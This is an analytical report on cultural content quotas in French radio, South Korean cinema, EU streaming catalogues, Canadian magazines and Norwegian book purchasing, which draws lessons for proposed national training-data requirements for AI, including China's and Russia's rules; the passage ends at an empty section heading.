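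In one hour of the log, from 10 to 11 am on 30 March 2015, Skyrock played 13 songs to around 300,000 listeners. Five of them (38 percent) were in French. All five were by rappers and less than seven months old, and two were by Soprano.

Kyle and Niu found that most stations fell short of their French-language quotas over the period, but their method may overstate the shortfall. They divided French minutes by all minutes of music, while the official calculation excludes instrumentals, which are common on dance stations. According to the monitoring company's own figures, the share of French songs across the stations was 41 percent in 2018, one percentage point above the legal requirement.

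The quota clearly changed what stations played. Fun Radio played very few French songs during hours when the quota didn't apply and consistently more when it did.

Kyle and Niu then compared the actual audience for French songs with the audience those songs would have had if every station had met its quota exactly in every quarter-hour. On private stations, the actual audience was well below this benchmark. The gap was largest for stations with a 35 percent quota and smaller for those with a 40 percent quota. On public stations, which depend less on advertising, the audience was above the benchmark.

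This comparison can't prove that private stations were saving French songs for quiet hours. A station that played 30 percent French songs around the clock, against a quota of 35, would also fall below the benchmark. To isolate the timing, Kyle and Niu estimated an equation for each quarter-hour:

*minutes of French music = station's usual level + a × log(audience) + b × (1 if the quota applies, 0 if not)*

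A negative *a* could mean that stations avoid French songs when many people are listening, or that French songs make people switch off. To separate the two, Kyle and Niu used instrumental variables, a method that here keeps only the part of the audience predictable from the hour, month and type of day. People listen on the way to work at 8 am more or less regardless of what is on, so that part of the audience shouldn't depend on the songs. In the simplest version of the equation, this correction more than doubled the size of *a*, from −0.10 to −0.23.

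A fuller set of estimates also covers English-language songs and everything that isn't music. Converted into minutes per quarter-hour, they come to:

| | French songs | English songs | Ads and talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the quota applies | +1.60 | −1.69 | +0.15 |
| When the audience doubles | −0.19 | −0.14 | +0.43 |

The average quarter-hour has 3.1 minutes of French songs and 6.8 minutes of English ones. The quota therefore increases French airtime by about half, almost entirely at the expense of English songs. When more people are listening, stations play less music to make room for ads and talk, and they cut French songs proportionally more. Kyle and Niu estimate that when the audience is about 2.7 times as large, stations cut French songs by 10 percent and English songs by 3 percent.

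Stations shift French songs away from busy hours, but only modestly. On these estimates, the audience would have to grow about 300-fold before the cut in French songs offset the increase from the quota.

The method assumes that the time of day affects playlists only through the size of the audience, which may not be true. People listening at 8 am may well have different tastes from those listening at 9 pm, and a station that catered to both would produce some of the same pattern without trying to get around the quota.

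Stations that gained audience between 2013 and 2016 shifted songs somewhat more than those that lost it. The successful stations also responded more to the quota itself, playing 1.9 extra minutes of French songs per quarter-hour when it applied, compared with 0.7 at the others. Kyle and Niu do not claim that shifting songs caused the success.

Richardson's main prediction, that the audience for local music rises by less than its airtime, holds up on private stations. But the study shows that this happened because of when stations played local songs, and weekly average audiences can't show whether listeners also switched stations mid-song, as one would expect from the model. Richardson's other predictions are that even stations the quota doesn't bind will play more local music, and that advertising will fall. Kyle and Niu test neither, and their data don't distinguish ads from talk. They also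 don't measure whether stations became more alike. The only case that suggests they did is Latina, a Latin music station that, according to Provendier and Victory, had to change its format and play zouk, a Caribbean style, to find enough songs that counted as French.

AI developers could make a similar choice about timing. If a law counted local tokens over the whole of training, a developer could put them at the stage it thought would affect the finished model least, and a regulator who checked only the total wouldn't notice.

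### Enforcement and recent reform

In the period that Kyle and Niu studied, there were about 7 to 10 violations a year, and sanctions were mild. The present regulator, Arcom, still finds stations well short of their targets. Puremédias' *L'Arcom met en demeure la radio Voltage* (2026) reports that Voltage, a dance station, averaged 28.8 percent French songs in the last three months of 2025, against a requirement of 35 percent. Radio Nova played 11.1 percent new French-language artists or releases, against a requirement of 15 percent. Both received formal notices, and Voltage could next face anything from a fine to the loss of its licence.

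Arcom and the national music centre held a consultation on musical diversity from November 2025 to February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Arcom and CNM opened consultation on inquiry into discovery exhibition and publishing*). In July the two bodies avoided proposing any changes, such as a new quota, and told radio stations and the music industry to settle the matter between themselves (Burnod, 2026, *Arcom / CNM*). In October the Senate began debating a bill with measures for radio (Burnod, 2026, *Radio / PPL Lafon*).

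### How much credit the quota deserves

The quota's defenders have a reasonable case. French songs went from as little as 5 percent of the music on some stations to about 40 percent across the sector. Even the commercial stations that fight the cap on repetition accept the principle of a quota. Provendier and Victory think the quota may have pushed some stations to encourage French-language music that didn't exist before. French rap is now so plentiful that Skyrock has no trouble meeting its quota.

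Streaming services, which have no such quota, told the two deputies that French-language songs, particularly urban music, were an important part of listening. They also said that about 80 percent of listening came from users' own playlists, so the songs' popularity looks like real demand. Years of French songs on the radio may have created that demand, or people may just like songs in their own language. Ferreira and Waldfogel found a growing preference for domestic music across 22 countries, so France may not need a special explanation.

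The quota for new music may have mattered more than Kyle and Niu concluded. They found that stations played more new music than required, which would mean that the quota had little effect. But their measure seems to include new songs in every language, while the law counts only French ones. New French songs took up 1.5 of the roughly 9.8 minutes of music in an average quarter-hour, or 16 percent, which is below the 20 or 25 percent that most stations had to reach. That average includes the night, when the quota doesn't apply.

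Provendier and Victory's first recommendation, 25 years after the law passed, was to study how far the quotas had caused the success of French songs. Until someone does that convincingly, the best evidence is probably a comparison between genres. Skyrock and Fun Radio both had to meet the 35 percent quota. Skyrock could do so easily with French rap, while Fun Radio mostly dropped French songs as soon as the quota hours ended. French-language tracks still make up only about 3 percent of the electronic music catalogue, by one estimate in Provendier and Victory, because French artists in that genre more often sing in English.

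Those artists haven't necessarily suffered for it. Along with rap, dance and electronic music was among the leading genres in the 2025 awards for new French-produced releases that did well abroad, according to What the France's *CNM*. If a quota were enough to create French-language music, it should have done so in electronic music too. More likely, the quota gave extra airtime to rappers who already wanted to work in French and had much less effect on musicians who didn't.

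## Film quotas in South Korean cinemas and European streaming catalogues

A French radio station has to play enough songs to fill its quota, though it can play them late in the evening. A streaming service can meet a catalogue quota with films that nobody watches. South Korea's cinema quota falls between the two, because cinemas have to show local films on a set number of days but people can choose not to see them.

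### South Korea's two quotas

From the late 1950s until 1986, South Korea limited imports of foreign films. At first the government gave import rights to companies that made or exported successful Korean films, but this led to repeated disputes over how to define quality. In 1966 it switched to a simple count, under which companies had to screen three Korean films for every foreign film they imported.

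*The effects of protection in cultural industries* (Parc, 2016) shows that companies obeyed this rule and that it failed anyway. Foreign films made up about a quarter of the films in cinemas, as the government intended, but between 1965 and 1986 they accounted for 62.3 percent of ticket sales on average. In 1975 the average foreign film drew 13 times as many people as the average Korean one. Producers made Korean films quickly and cheaply to earn the right to import a foreign hit. Few of these "quota quickies" could sell abroad, and exports fell from almost 80 films a year in the 1970s to 17 a year in the early 1980s.

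An AI developer could do the same thing for much less money by using a language model to write or translate local text. A training-data requirement that counted tokens in the local language without excluding machine-written text would encourage developers to mass-produce text just to meet it, as film producers did with quota quickies.

South Korea's other quota, the screen quota, also began in 1966. From 1986 it required each cinema to show Korean films on 146 days a year, or two days in five. HanCinema's *Korea Agrees to Slash Screen Quota for Domestic Films* describes steady American pressure to dismantle it. In January 2006, as South Korea and the United States prepared for free-trade talks, the South Korean government announced that it would halve the quota to 73 days from July. According to the Taipei Times (2006), the government was confident that the industry could cope because Korean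 films' market share had grown to nearly 60 percent.

### What happened after the cut

Korean films lost ground at first after the quota cut. Their ticket sales fell 11 percent, from about 246 million in 2003–05 to 219 million in 2007–09, while sales for Hollywood films rose by about 76 million. If Korean films had a little under 60 percent of the market before the cut, these figures imply that they had a little under half afterwards.

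The average audience for a Korean film fell much further, from about 1.1 million to 640,000. Most of that drop happened because the industry released more films (roughly 340 in the later period, up from 220), so each had a smaller share of the total audience.

Parc finds a strong recovery from these losses after 2009, and an average domestic share of 54 percent over about a decade, most of which followed the quota cut.

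Parc also doubts that the cut caused the temporary fall, for two reasons. The number of Korean films followed much the same path as before, and admissions to foreign films were almost flat from 2008 onward, so there was no rush to see them. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a comparison starting in 2008 leaves out any audience Hollywood gained in the first year and a half after the cut.

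Parc thinks a more likely cause is that investment in Korean films dropped sharply between 2006 and 2007, which left cinemas short of Korean blockbusters. But Parc mentions the quota cut as one of the changes that made investors cautious. If investors held back because they expected less protection, the cut did reduce the audience for Korean films, by reducing the money available to make them. Parc also suggests that Koreans wanted more variety. The number of foreign films from outside the United States rose from 101 in 2006 to 457 in 2013.

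The cut is also weak evidence of what would happen to an industry that depended on its quota. Korean films were selling nearly 60 percent of tickets at the time, so most cinemas probably wanted to show them on more than the required 40 percent of days anyway.

### What made the industry strong

Supporters of the screen quota argue that it kept cinemas open to Korean films while the industry was too weak to compete. They can point out that Korean films' market share rose from 39.7 percent in 1999 to 50.1 percent in 2001, while the full quota was in force, and that few other countries' film industries have competed successfully with Hollywood.

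Parc objects that the quota can't by itself explain the turnaround, because it stayed at 146 days from 1986 to 2006 while audiences for Korean films first shrank and then boomed. Some supporters reply that the government didn't actively enforce the quota until 1993, which would fit the timing of the turnaround much better. Researchers disagree about this, and there are no daily data on what cinemas showed that could resolve the disagreement.

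Parc gives most of the credit to competition. In the 1980s the government ended the import quota and loosened the ties between producing and importing films. Two agreements with the United States also let Hollywood studios distribute their own films in South Korea, and Korean companies lost much of their easy income from imports. Conglomerates such as Samsung and SK invested in Hollywood projects, most of which failed, and then turned to Korean films, using what they had learned about how American studios finance, produce and distribute. *Wedding Story*, the first film planned this way, succeeded in 1992, and blockbusters such as *Shiri* and *JSA* followed around the end of the decade.

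Subsidies don't explain the boom well, because they were small and mostly came after it. Parc estimates them at 2 to 3 percent of the film industry's value added from the late 1990s to 2006, and about 8 percent from 2007 to 2011. In France the figure was 30 to 65 percent in 2011. But the government also gave help that is not counted in these figures. In 1993 President Kim Young-sam remarked that *Jurassic Park* was worth the sales of 1.5 million Hyundai cars. The government then reclassified film as manufacturing, which gave filmmakers access to bank loans for the first time, several years before the boom.

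The evidence against the import quota is strong. The quota rewarded companies for making films that people didn't want to see, and the large gap in average audience between foreign and Korean films vanished soon after it ended. It is harder to tell whether the screen quota mattered. The requirement that every cinema show some Korean films may have reassured conglomerates deciding whether to finance them, and attendance figures can't rule that out. Parc's study acknowledges support from the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade.

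A guaranteed number of screening days isn't enough to build a strong film industry. Hervas-Drane and Noam list quotas of 63 days in Brazil, which introduced its first cinema quota in 1926, and 73 days in Spain. Both are close to South Korea's reduced quota, but local films don't regularly outsell Hollywood's in either country.

### How the European Union counts a catalogue

The European Commission recommends counting titles separately in each national catalogue when applying the European Union's 30 percent quota, so a service can't offset a mostly American catalogue in Ireland with a more European one in Italy. The country where a service is based enforces the quota for all of the service's EU catalogues. The Netherlands, where Netflix is based, is responsible for Netflix's catalogues throughout the EU.

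Small services are exempt. The Commission suggests exempting those with a turnover of up to €2 million a year, and Cullen International's *New AVMS Directive European Commission guidelines on promotion of EU works* (2020) gives the audience threshold as less than 1 percent of the users of similar services. The guidelines count users because there were no independently verified figures for how much people watched, and a quota on viewing would have needed those figures.

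The directive largely leaves national law to decide how services must give European works prominence. Austria requires services to identify European works clearly, which they might do with a label. Bulgaria's law also covers a search option for these works, a place for them in the service's advertising and a section that viewers can reach from the homepage.

Some countries also set stricter quotas. France requires 60 percent European works and 40 percent works originally in French, but can lower both figures for a service that commits to investing in new French-language productions. In Portugal, half of the 30 percent must be Portuguese-language works made by independent producers in the previous five years, so a service cannot fill that half with old films.

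### Do services comply?

Compliance is excellent in the reports of national governments, where European works made up 64 percent of catalogues on average in 2021. But those reports covered only 37 percent of the services subject to the rule and tended to include only the smaller local ones, according to the European Commission's *Detailed reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2024).

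A study for the Commission instead counted the titles of 1,062 services in February 2023 and found an average of 35 percent. National averages ranged from 27 percent in Hungary to 48 percent in France, and Greece, Estonia and Bulgaria were also below 30 percent. Individual services varied much more:

| Service | Catalogue | European share |
|---|---|---|
| Mubi | Italy | 64% |
| Amazon Prime Video | Italy | 53% |
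| Amazon Prime Video | Ireland | 28% |
| Apple TV+ | Italy and Ireland | 14% |
| Disney+ | Italy and Ireland | 12% |

Suppose a service has 1,000 titles, of which 120 are European, the same share as Disney+. It could reach 30 percent by adding about 257 European titles. It could also reach 30 percent by deleting 600 non-European titles, which would leave subscribers with the same 120 European titles and only 280 others.

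The average share of European works in streaming catalogues shows no clear effect of the quota. An earlier study for the Commission, with a smaller sample, found a share of 36 percent in 2021. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a public body that collects data on the industry, found 32 percent in both September 2022 and June 2025. The share might have fallen without the quota, but nobody has shown that it would have.

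EU media regulators are more confident that the quotas work. The European Media Board's *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (2026) states that they "have proven effectiveness" but gives no figures. The board's members are the authorities that enforce the quotas.

### Why a share of titles isn't a share of viewing

European titles are plentiful but often hard to find. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability*, European works make up 46 percent of the distinct titles available in the EU. When each title is counted once for every catalogue that carries it, the European share falls to 32 percent and the American share rises from 33 to 48 percent. The average American title therefore appears in about twice as many catalogues as the average European one.

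Many of the European titles are also old. In the 2023 count, European works released since 2017 made up 11.6 percent of all works in the sample, or about a third of the European share. Roughly two-thirds of the European works were therefore at least six years old. Services can also rely on films. EU countries produced 24 percent of the films in catalogues but only 15 percent of the television seasons. An old film that few people watch counts as much as a popular new series.

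What people actually watch depends on how popular each title is:

*local share of viewing = (local titles × views per local title) ÷ views of all titles*

Under South Korea's import quota, Korean films were about 75 percent of the titles but sold only 38 percent of the tickets, so the average foreign film drew about five times as many people as the average Korean one. If European titles did equally badly against the rest of a streaming catalogue, a service with 30 percent European titles would have about 8 percent European viewing. The real figure is probably higher, since some European series are very popular, but the service would meet the quota either way.

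Of the broadcasting quotas, a catalogue quota is the closest parallel to a training-data requirement, because both apply to a stored collection. How often a model trains on a document corresponds to how often people watch a title. A developer could store a lot of Greek text but rarely train on it, much as a streaming service can keep an old comedy in its catalogue but make it hard to find. A law would therefore have to count the tokens the model trains on rather than the tokens in storage.

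Low-quality filler could do more harm in training data than in a film catalogue. Viewers can ignore a bad film, but a model learns from all the text it is trained on, so filler could make it worse.

### When audiences have somewhere else to go

A content rule can increase local production and still shrink the audience for it. Suppose a pay-television service has a million subscribers, half of whom watch its local drama. A new rule requires the service to double its output of local drama, so it raises its price and 200,000 subscribers leave. If half of the remaining 800,000 watch local drama, the audience has fallen from 500,000 to 400,000.

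A quota can also reduce local production. If a service meets it by dropping popular foreign programs, it may lose so many subscribers that it can no longer afford as much local drama. Both outcomes are theoretical, and they are more likely when subscribers can easily leave.

Hervas-Drane and Noam use a mathematical model to examine quotas when people can get foreign work from another source. In the model, viewers in two countries want variety, and each government wants its citizens to watch more domestic work. A quota keeps some foreign titles off the market, which pushes people toward domestic ones. File sharing then lets people get the missing titles with a little time and effort.

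Once that happens, the quota no longer controls what people watch, and the effort they spend getting around it is wasted. Subsidies also become less worthwhile, because each extra domestic title must compete with everything people can download. Even a government that wants its citizens to watch domestic work may therefore do better to abolish the quota and subsidise fewer productions. The Spanish economy ministry and research centres at the IESE business school and Columbia University funded the study.

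In the model, viewers have no preference for domestic work. This may understate the effect of quotas, since Ferreira and Waldfogel found a strong preference for local music in 22 countries. The quota in the model also blocks foreign titles, which the European rule doesn't do. A subscriber who wants an American series can usually find it on the same service as the European titles, without resorting to piracy. The catalogue quota therefore avoids the wasted effort in the model, but it can do little to change what people watch.

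If a training-data requirement applied only to domestic developers and made their models worse, users could switch to foreign models, and the local text would influence fewer answers than before the requirement.

### Requiring investment instead of titles

An investment obligation that requires new work, as Australia's does, can't be met with old titles. But it doesn't guarantee an audience either, and a service could spend the whole amount on one expensive series.

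The European directive lets member states impose such obligations on services that target their viewers, even if those services are based in another EU country. France does so, and according to Cineuropa, the French rule led Apple TV+ to sign an agreement in January 2025 to invest more in French and European work.

Broadcast's *Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and others accounted for 14% of European drama* reports that global streaming services provided 24 percent of spending on original European productions in 2024, up from 8 percent in 2020. The article attributes part of this growth to rules such as the directive. It is hard to say how much, because these companies were expanding quickly in those years and needed new programs anyway.

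The most detailed argument against both quotas and investment obligations comes from a study that Netflix commissioned. Frontier Economics' *Stimulating Screen Production Investment* (2024) estimates that restrictions equivalent to a content quota reduce broadcasters' investment in local content by 8.2 percent, while a basic incentive program, such as a tax credit for productions, increases it by 6.5 percent.

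The first estimate doesn't come from observing what happened when countries adopted quotas. Frontier Economics' *The Relationship Between Content Investment and Policy* (2024) explains the method, which compares 27 countries from 2018 to 2022 using roughly this equation:

*log(investment) = a × restrictiveness + b × incentives + effects of population, income, language and year*

The OECD index of restrictiveness combines 86 measures, including limits on foreign ownership, the movement of people and competition, so a country could score as restrictive without having a strict quota. The estimate also relies mainly on differences between countries, because policies hardly changed in those five years. If countries with weak television industries tend to protect them more, the estimate will link restrictions to low investment even if the restrictions did no harm.

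The study also contradicts itself on Colombia. It presents the country as having attracted productions without imposing quotas or financial obligations on streaming services, but a footnote lists Colombia among the countries with catalogue quotas. The evidence from France is more useful. The French regulator found that investment obligations had helped push up prices, as productions competed for talent and studios. Some of the required money therefore probably paid for higher costs instead of more programs.

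The study doesn't measure whether any of these policies achieve their cultural goals. Incentives also use public money and can benefit companies such as Netflix, whereas an investment obligation makes Netflix pay.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the European Union planned to propose legislation revising the directive in the third quarter of 2026, and held a public consultation from February to May. The European Media Board wants to keep the quotas and the national investment schemes, but has called for more thought about what should count as a European work.

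The Commission has objected to Germany's plan for an investment obligation. The Austrian chamber of commerce, whose telecoms and broadcasting section opposes such obligations, welcomed the decision in September (WKÖ, 2026). It cited media reports that the Commission had questioned whether the plan was proportionate and had found no empirical evidence for the rate Germany chose. Austria has been discussing an obligation of up to 12 percent and would presumably have to justify that rate too.

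## Magazine protection in Canada and book purchasing in Norway

Governments have mostly protected print without quotas. In the 1990s Canada tried to stop certain foreign magazines from selling advertising to Canadian companies. Norway has bought copies of new Norwegian books for its libraries since 1965. Trade law treats the two approaches very differently, and the same rules could apply to a training-data requirement.

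### Canada's tax on split-run magazines

A split-run is a local edition of a foreign magazine that reuses most of the original articles but carries advertising aimed at local readers. Some add a few local pages.

As with American films, sales at home have already covered most of the cost of a split-run's articles, so it can charge Canadian advertisers much less per page than a Canadian magazine can. The Canadian government feared that advertisers would switch to split-runs, leaving Canadian magazines unable to pay their writers.

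Canada banned imports of split-runs, but Time Warner got around the ban by sending the articles for *Sports Illustrated* to Canada electronically and producing the Canadian edition there. Scow (2015), in *The Sports Illustrated Canada Controversy*, says this violated the spirit of the law. In December 1995 Canada responded with an 80 percent tax on a split-run's advertising revenue, before costs were deducted. *Sports Illustrated Canada* closed soon afterwards, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

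The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996. According to the WTO's appeal report, *Canada* (1997), Canada argued that it was taxing advertising, a service, and had made no commitments on advertising under the WTO's separate agreement on services. The United States replied that by this logic a country could tax the rental of foreign cars and claim to be regulating only a service.

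The two sides also disagreed about whether a split-run and a Canadian magazine were the same kind of product. Canada argued that articles about Canadian people and events couldn't be equivalent to articles written for Americans. It added that the tax didn't distinguish between foreign and domestic magazines.

A WTO panel ruled against Canada's import ban, its tax on split-run magazines and its cheaper postal rates for Canadian magazines. On appeal, the Appellate Body also ruled against the tax, finding that split-runs and Canadian magazines compete. It rejected a postal subsidy that the panel had accepted, because the government had paid the money to the post office rather than to publishers. Subsidies paid directly to Canadian publishers remained legal.

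Canada repealed the ban and the tax, then prepared a law to stop foreign publishers from selling advertising aimed at Canadians. The United States threatened to retaliate against other Canadian exports, and in 1999 the two countries reached a compromise. Foreign magazines could eventually sell up to 18 percent of their advertising space to Canadian advertisers without adding Canadian articles. Canadian companies could deduct the full cost of an advertisement from their taxable income if at least 80 percent of the magazine's editorial content was original to Canada, and half the cost otherwise. The government also set up a fund for Canadian magazines, initially worth C$150 million over three years.

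It is hard to say how much these measures helped Canadian magazines. The tax removed a competitor but didn't fund any Canadian articles, so Canadian magazines gained only if advertisers moved their money to them rather than to television. The 1999 compromise didn't quickly destroy the largest titles, and the news magazine *Maclean's* remained a weekly until 2017. But the new fund started at about the time the market opened, so the magazines' survival doesn't show that protection was unnecessary. By the time *Maclean's* went monthly, magazines in many countries were losing advertising to the internet.

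### How Norway buys books

Norway's policy also began with a fear of cheap imports. Halvorsen, Neple and Bjerke (2020), in *Logikker i strid*, an evaluation of the country's support for literature, report that the number of new Norwegian novels fell from 199 in 1950 to 86 in 1964. Publishers could instead translate bestsellers that had already succeeded elsewhere. (The figures left out westerns and children's books. With those included, publishers issued as many Norwegian-language books in 1963 as in 1938, so the crisis was mainly one of serious literature.)

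In 1959 Henrik Hjartøy, the head of Oslo's public library, suggested that libraries buy the books and the state help pay. The scheme started in 1965. Arts Council Norway (Kulturrådet) bought 1,000 copies of almost every new Norwegian novel, short story collection, play and book of poetry, and gave them to public libraries. A publisher could therefore count on selling 1,000 copies before it risked any money on a book.

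By 2020 the council was buying 703 printed copies of each adult fiction title and at least 1,650 of each children's title. Libraries must keep the books for five years.

At first the council left publishers to judge quality, but it soon worried that they would use the scheme to sell worthless books. Committees now judge the books, and the one for adult prose has five regular members, who in 2025 included authors, critics and librarians. Two of them read each book, and if they disagree or are unsure, up to three more people read it. The committee considers whether the book is a coherent literary work, well enough written and properly edited.

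According to Kulturrådet's *Rapport fra vurderingsutvalget for ny norsk skjønnlitteratur for voksne, prosa 2025*, the committee accepted 195 of 230 titles under the main scheme, which buys every book that meets the minimum standard. It accepted 6 of 75 under a smaller scheme with a fixed budget, meant mostly for new and small publishers. One publisher had submitted 43 of those 75, and the committee rejected them all. Since 2026, publishers have been limited to three titles per deadline under the smaller scheme.

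In 2025, the state paid NOK 256,000 (about US$25,000) for each adult prose title, including NOK 100,000 to the author, according to Kulturdirektoratet's *Betalingstabeller for den automatiske innkjøpsordningen for ny norsk skjønnlitteratur for voksne*. The council's five purchasing schemes had a total budget of NOK 133 million in 2020, almost exactly what public libraries spent on all their own books and other media in 2018.

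One of the five schemes pays for translations into Norwegian. Kulturrådet's *Rapport fra vurderingsutvalget for oversatt litteratur* shows that Kulturrådet bought 132 titles under the scheme in 2025, on a budget of about NOK 17 million. Norway pays to make some foreign books available in Norwegian, whereas Canada used a tax to try to keep foreign magazines out.

### Paying for books that few people borrow

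The evaluations agree that the scheme helped publishers bring out more Norwegian literature and a wider range of it. Freihow (2001), in *Den edle hensikt*, counted more than 10,000 titles by over 2,000 authors in the first 35 years. But Freihow concluded that the scheme encouraged publishers to issue too many books, and that nobody in the industry seemed to disagree.

Some of the books the council bought were bad. In 1968 it bought a parody of modern poetry that the literary scholar Willy Dahl had published under a false name and claimed to have written in one working day. Twenty years later the novelist Edvard Hoem complained that Norway had a large literature without readers, and blamed poor quality rather than daring experiment.

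Freihow's figures give some support to the complaint about readers. The state bought about 10.6 million copies, and Freihow conservatively estimates that people borrowed them 12 to 15 million times. That is 1.1 to 1.4 loans per copy, at a cost of more than NOK 100 per loan in 2000 prices.

Defenders reply that loans are the wrong measure, because the scheme exists to keep a literature alive in a language with few readers. Many authors also need years to find an audience, and the scheme helps support them until then. Roy Jacobsen, for example, had a small readership for ten years before his breakthrough novel. Freihow adds that the scheme's entire cost over 35 years equaled about two days of the state's tax revenue from North Sea oil.

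Of the 50 adult titles borrowed most from libraries in 2019, 33 were Norwegian, and Halvorsen and colleagues note that many were by authors with a high literary reputation. But the scheme may not have created this demand, since Norwegians might prefer Norwegian novels anyway, as listeners in many countries prefer local music.

Part of the problem is that large libraries receive more copies of obscure titles than they can use, while small ones, with one or two staff, struggle to promote some 600 new titles a year. In 2006 the council suggested buying 500 copies of each poetry book instead of 1,000, while still paying the poets for 1,000. Authors and publishers protested so strongly that the council dropped the idea.

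Books also arrive late. In 2019, adult novels in the main scheme took an average of 79 days after publication to reach the last library. Non-fiction titles from the waiting list took 227 days, by which time many readers had lost interest. Simple changes help. One library puts the new books on a shelf just inside the door and lends nearly all the titles.

Halvorsen and colleagues conclude that the scheme is much better at getting books written and published than at getting them read, and that it works best when publishers can predict the result. The adult non-fiction scheme has a fixed budget, and its committee bought only 142 of 391 titles in 2025, according to Kulturrådet's *Rapport fra vurderingsutvalget for ny norsk sakprosa for voksne 2025*. People in the book trade compare it to bingo because publishers can't rely on the money when they decide whether to commission a book.

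These findings deserve some caution because the council that runs the scheme also commissioned the evaluations of 1997, 2001 and 2020, and no one can observe how Norwegian publishing would have developed without the scheme. Still, the link between a guaranteed sale and a publisher's willingness to take a risk is simple, and both publishers and authors describe it.

### Restricting foreign text or paying for local text

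Canada's tax could remove foreign magazines from the market, but Canadian articles still depended on how advertisers responded. Norway pays for local books directly and leaves readers free to choose foreign ones. Its scheme can ensure that a local book exists and is available to borrow, but not that anyone will borrow it.

That weakness matters less for AI, because a novel that nobody borrows can be as useful for training a model in Norwegian as a bestseller of the same length and quality. A government that wanted more local training text could therefore pay for new writing without having to find readers for it. It could also digitise the texts it already holds, as Norway's national library has done.

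The amounts of text are small, though. If each book came to 100,000 tokens, the 10,000 titles in Freihow's count would total about a billion tokens, and large models train on trillions. Buying a copy for a library also doesn't give anyone permission to train a model on it.

AI could have an equivalent of split-runs. A foreign developer that has already paid for pretraining could fine-tune its model on a little local text and sell it as a national model for much less than a local competitor would need to charge. A rule that counted only fine-tuning data would let this model pass as local.

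### Trade rules on goods and services

Under the WTO's agreement on goods, a country can't require firms that mix, process or use a product to take a set proportion of it from domestic sources. A training-data requirement based on national origin would do almost exactly that, although the drafters were writing about physical products in 1947. The agreement's exception for cinema quotas doesn't cover training data.

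The prohibition applies only if training text counts as a good, and governments have disagreed since the 1990s about whether things delivered online are goods or services. If it counts as a service, a country must treat foreign suppliers equally only in the sectors where it has promised to do so, so the same requirement could be legal in one country and illegal in another.

In the magazine case, the Appellate Body held that a measure can fall under the agreements on both goods and services, so a government can't escape the rules on goods just by calling its measure a regulation of services. Canada lost with that argument over *Sports Illustrated*, but it might work better for training data because a web page, unlike a magazine, isn't a physical object that crosses a border.

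A requirement based on language would be harder to challenge as discrimination than one based on nationality, because a publisher in Paris could supply French text as easily as one in Montreal. But it would also let in foreign work, as Canada's French-language radio quota does. In *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA*, a report to Quebec's culture minister, Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues (2026) want the province's new law on French-language content to consider creators' origins and the place of production as well, partly because AI can now dub and translate easily. Those criteria would fit the law's cultural purpose better, but they would make it easier for another country to claim discrimination.

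Even a language rule could be challenged for its effects, since the 1997 ruling shows that neutral wording isn't a complete defence. A local developer might already train mostly on the local language, while a foreign one would have to retrain a global model for a single small market.

In an older dispute about free expression, the United States has argued that governments shouldn't restrict the flow of ideas across borders. Bernier replies that freedom of expression has limits and that people also have a right to take part in the cultural life of their community. When the United States opposed European television quotas in 1989, it relied on trade law rather than free expression.

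### Cultural exemptions and digital trade

The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement exempts most Canadian measures that concern cultural industries, but the United States may retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect, and the exemption doesn't prevent a complaint at the WTO. The United States took the magazine dispute to the WTO in 1996 because an earlier North American agreement had a similar exemption.

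Lawyers could also disagree about whether the exemption covers AI. Its list of cultural industries includes publishing, distributing or selling books, magazines and newspapers in "machine readable form". Canada could argue that a training corpus fits this description. The United States could answer that a local-content rule for training data regulates software developers, who aren't on the list.

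The exemption's future is uncertain. The agreement required a joint review in July 2026 and will expire in 2036 unless all three countries extend it. In June, Beaudoin and colleagues urged Quebec to defend the exemption and demand a real role in the negotiations. They pointed out that Canada had already given up its digital services tax under American pressure. Cultural policy was still in dispute when Canada broke off trade talks that summer.

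Trade pressure may weaken even a legal policy. South Korea halved its cinema quota before trade talks with the United States, even though WTO rules expressly allow such quotas.

The agreement's chapter on digital trade adds limits where the cultural exemption doesn't apply. A country may not treat a digital product worse because its author, developer or owner comes from another member country. Commercially distributed text and computer programs both count as digital products. A training-data requirement that applied to every developer might treat all models equally and still discriminate against American text.

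The chapter also restricts demands for a program's source code, although regulators can ask for it in a specific investigation. A regulator could probably require token counts for each data source, because those counts aren't source code. It might face more resistance if it asked for the program that selects and mixes the data.

Subsidies and grants fall outside the chapter's ban on discrimination, much as the WTO's rules on goods allow direct payments to domestic producers. Paying local publishers to produce training text would therefore carry much less legal risk for a government than requiring foreign developers to use that text.

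## China's and Russia's rules on domestic training data

Under a Chinese national standard in effect since November 2025, AI developers who use foreign training data should combine it with domestic data. In March 2026 the Russian government proposed a much stricter rule, under which only models trained entirely on Russian data could earn a special legal status. It dropped that condition about three months later. Both rules are based on where the data comes from, not its language, so they are closer to Canada's nationality test for songs than to France's language quota.

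### A "reasonable" mixture

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology*, contains safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Under clause 4.1.2, developers need several sources for each language and each type of data. If they have to use foreign data, it must be "reasonably combined" with domestic data.

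"Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A source can be a web domain, a data provider or an open dataset. An essay in Chinese on a Taiwanese website is therefore foreign, while an English article on a Beijing newspaper's website is domestic. Some cases are unclear because the standard has no test for where a source is from. For example, a website that a mainland company runs from servers in Singapore could plausibly count as either domestic or foreign, as could a dataset that the company compiles mostly from American web pages.

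Under Appendix B, the assessor reads the developer's records and checks that each batch of training data has a reasonable proportion of domestic to foreign data. The appendix doesn't give a number for this proportion. A developer that used no foreign data passes automatically.

The rules do set numerical requirements elsewhere. Developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 questions for testing what their models generate. Users must need no more than four clicks to stop a service from training on what they type.

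The standard may leave out a percentage because DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and other AI companies helped draft it and would have had to meet one. The drafters may also have thought no single figure would suit both a general chatbot and a specialised model. A rule without a figure might be easier to defend in a trade dispute, since the WTO's ban on domestic mixing rules for goods concerns set proportions.

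### Which way the clause points

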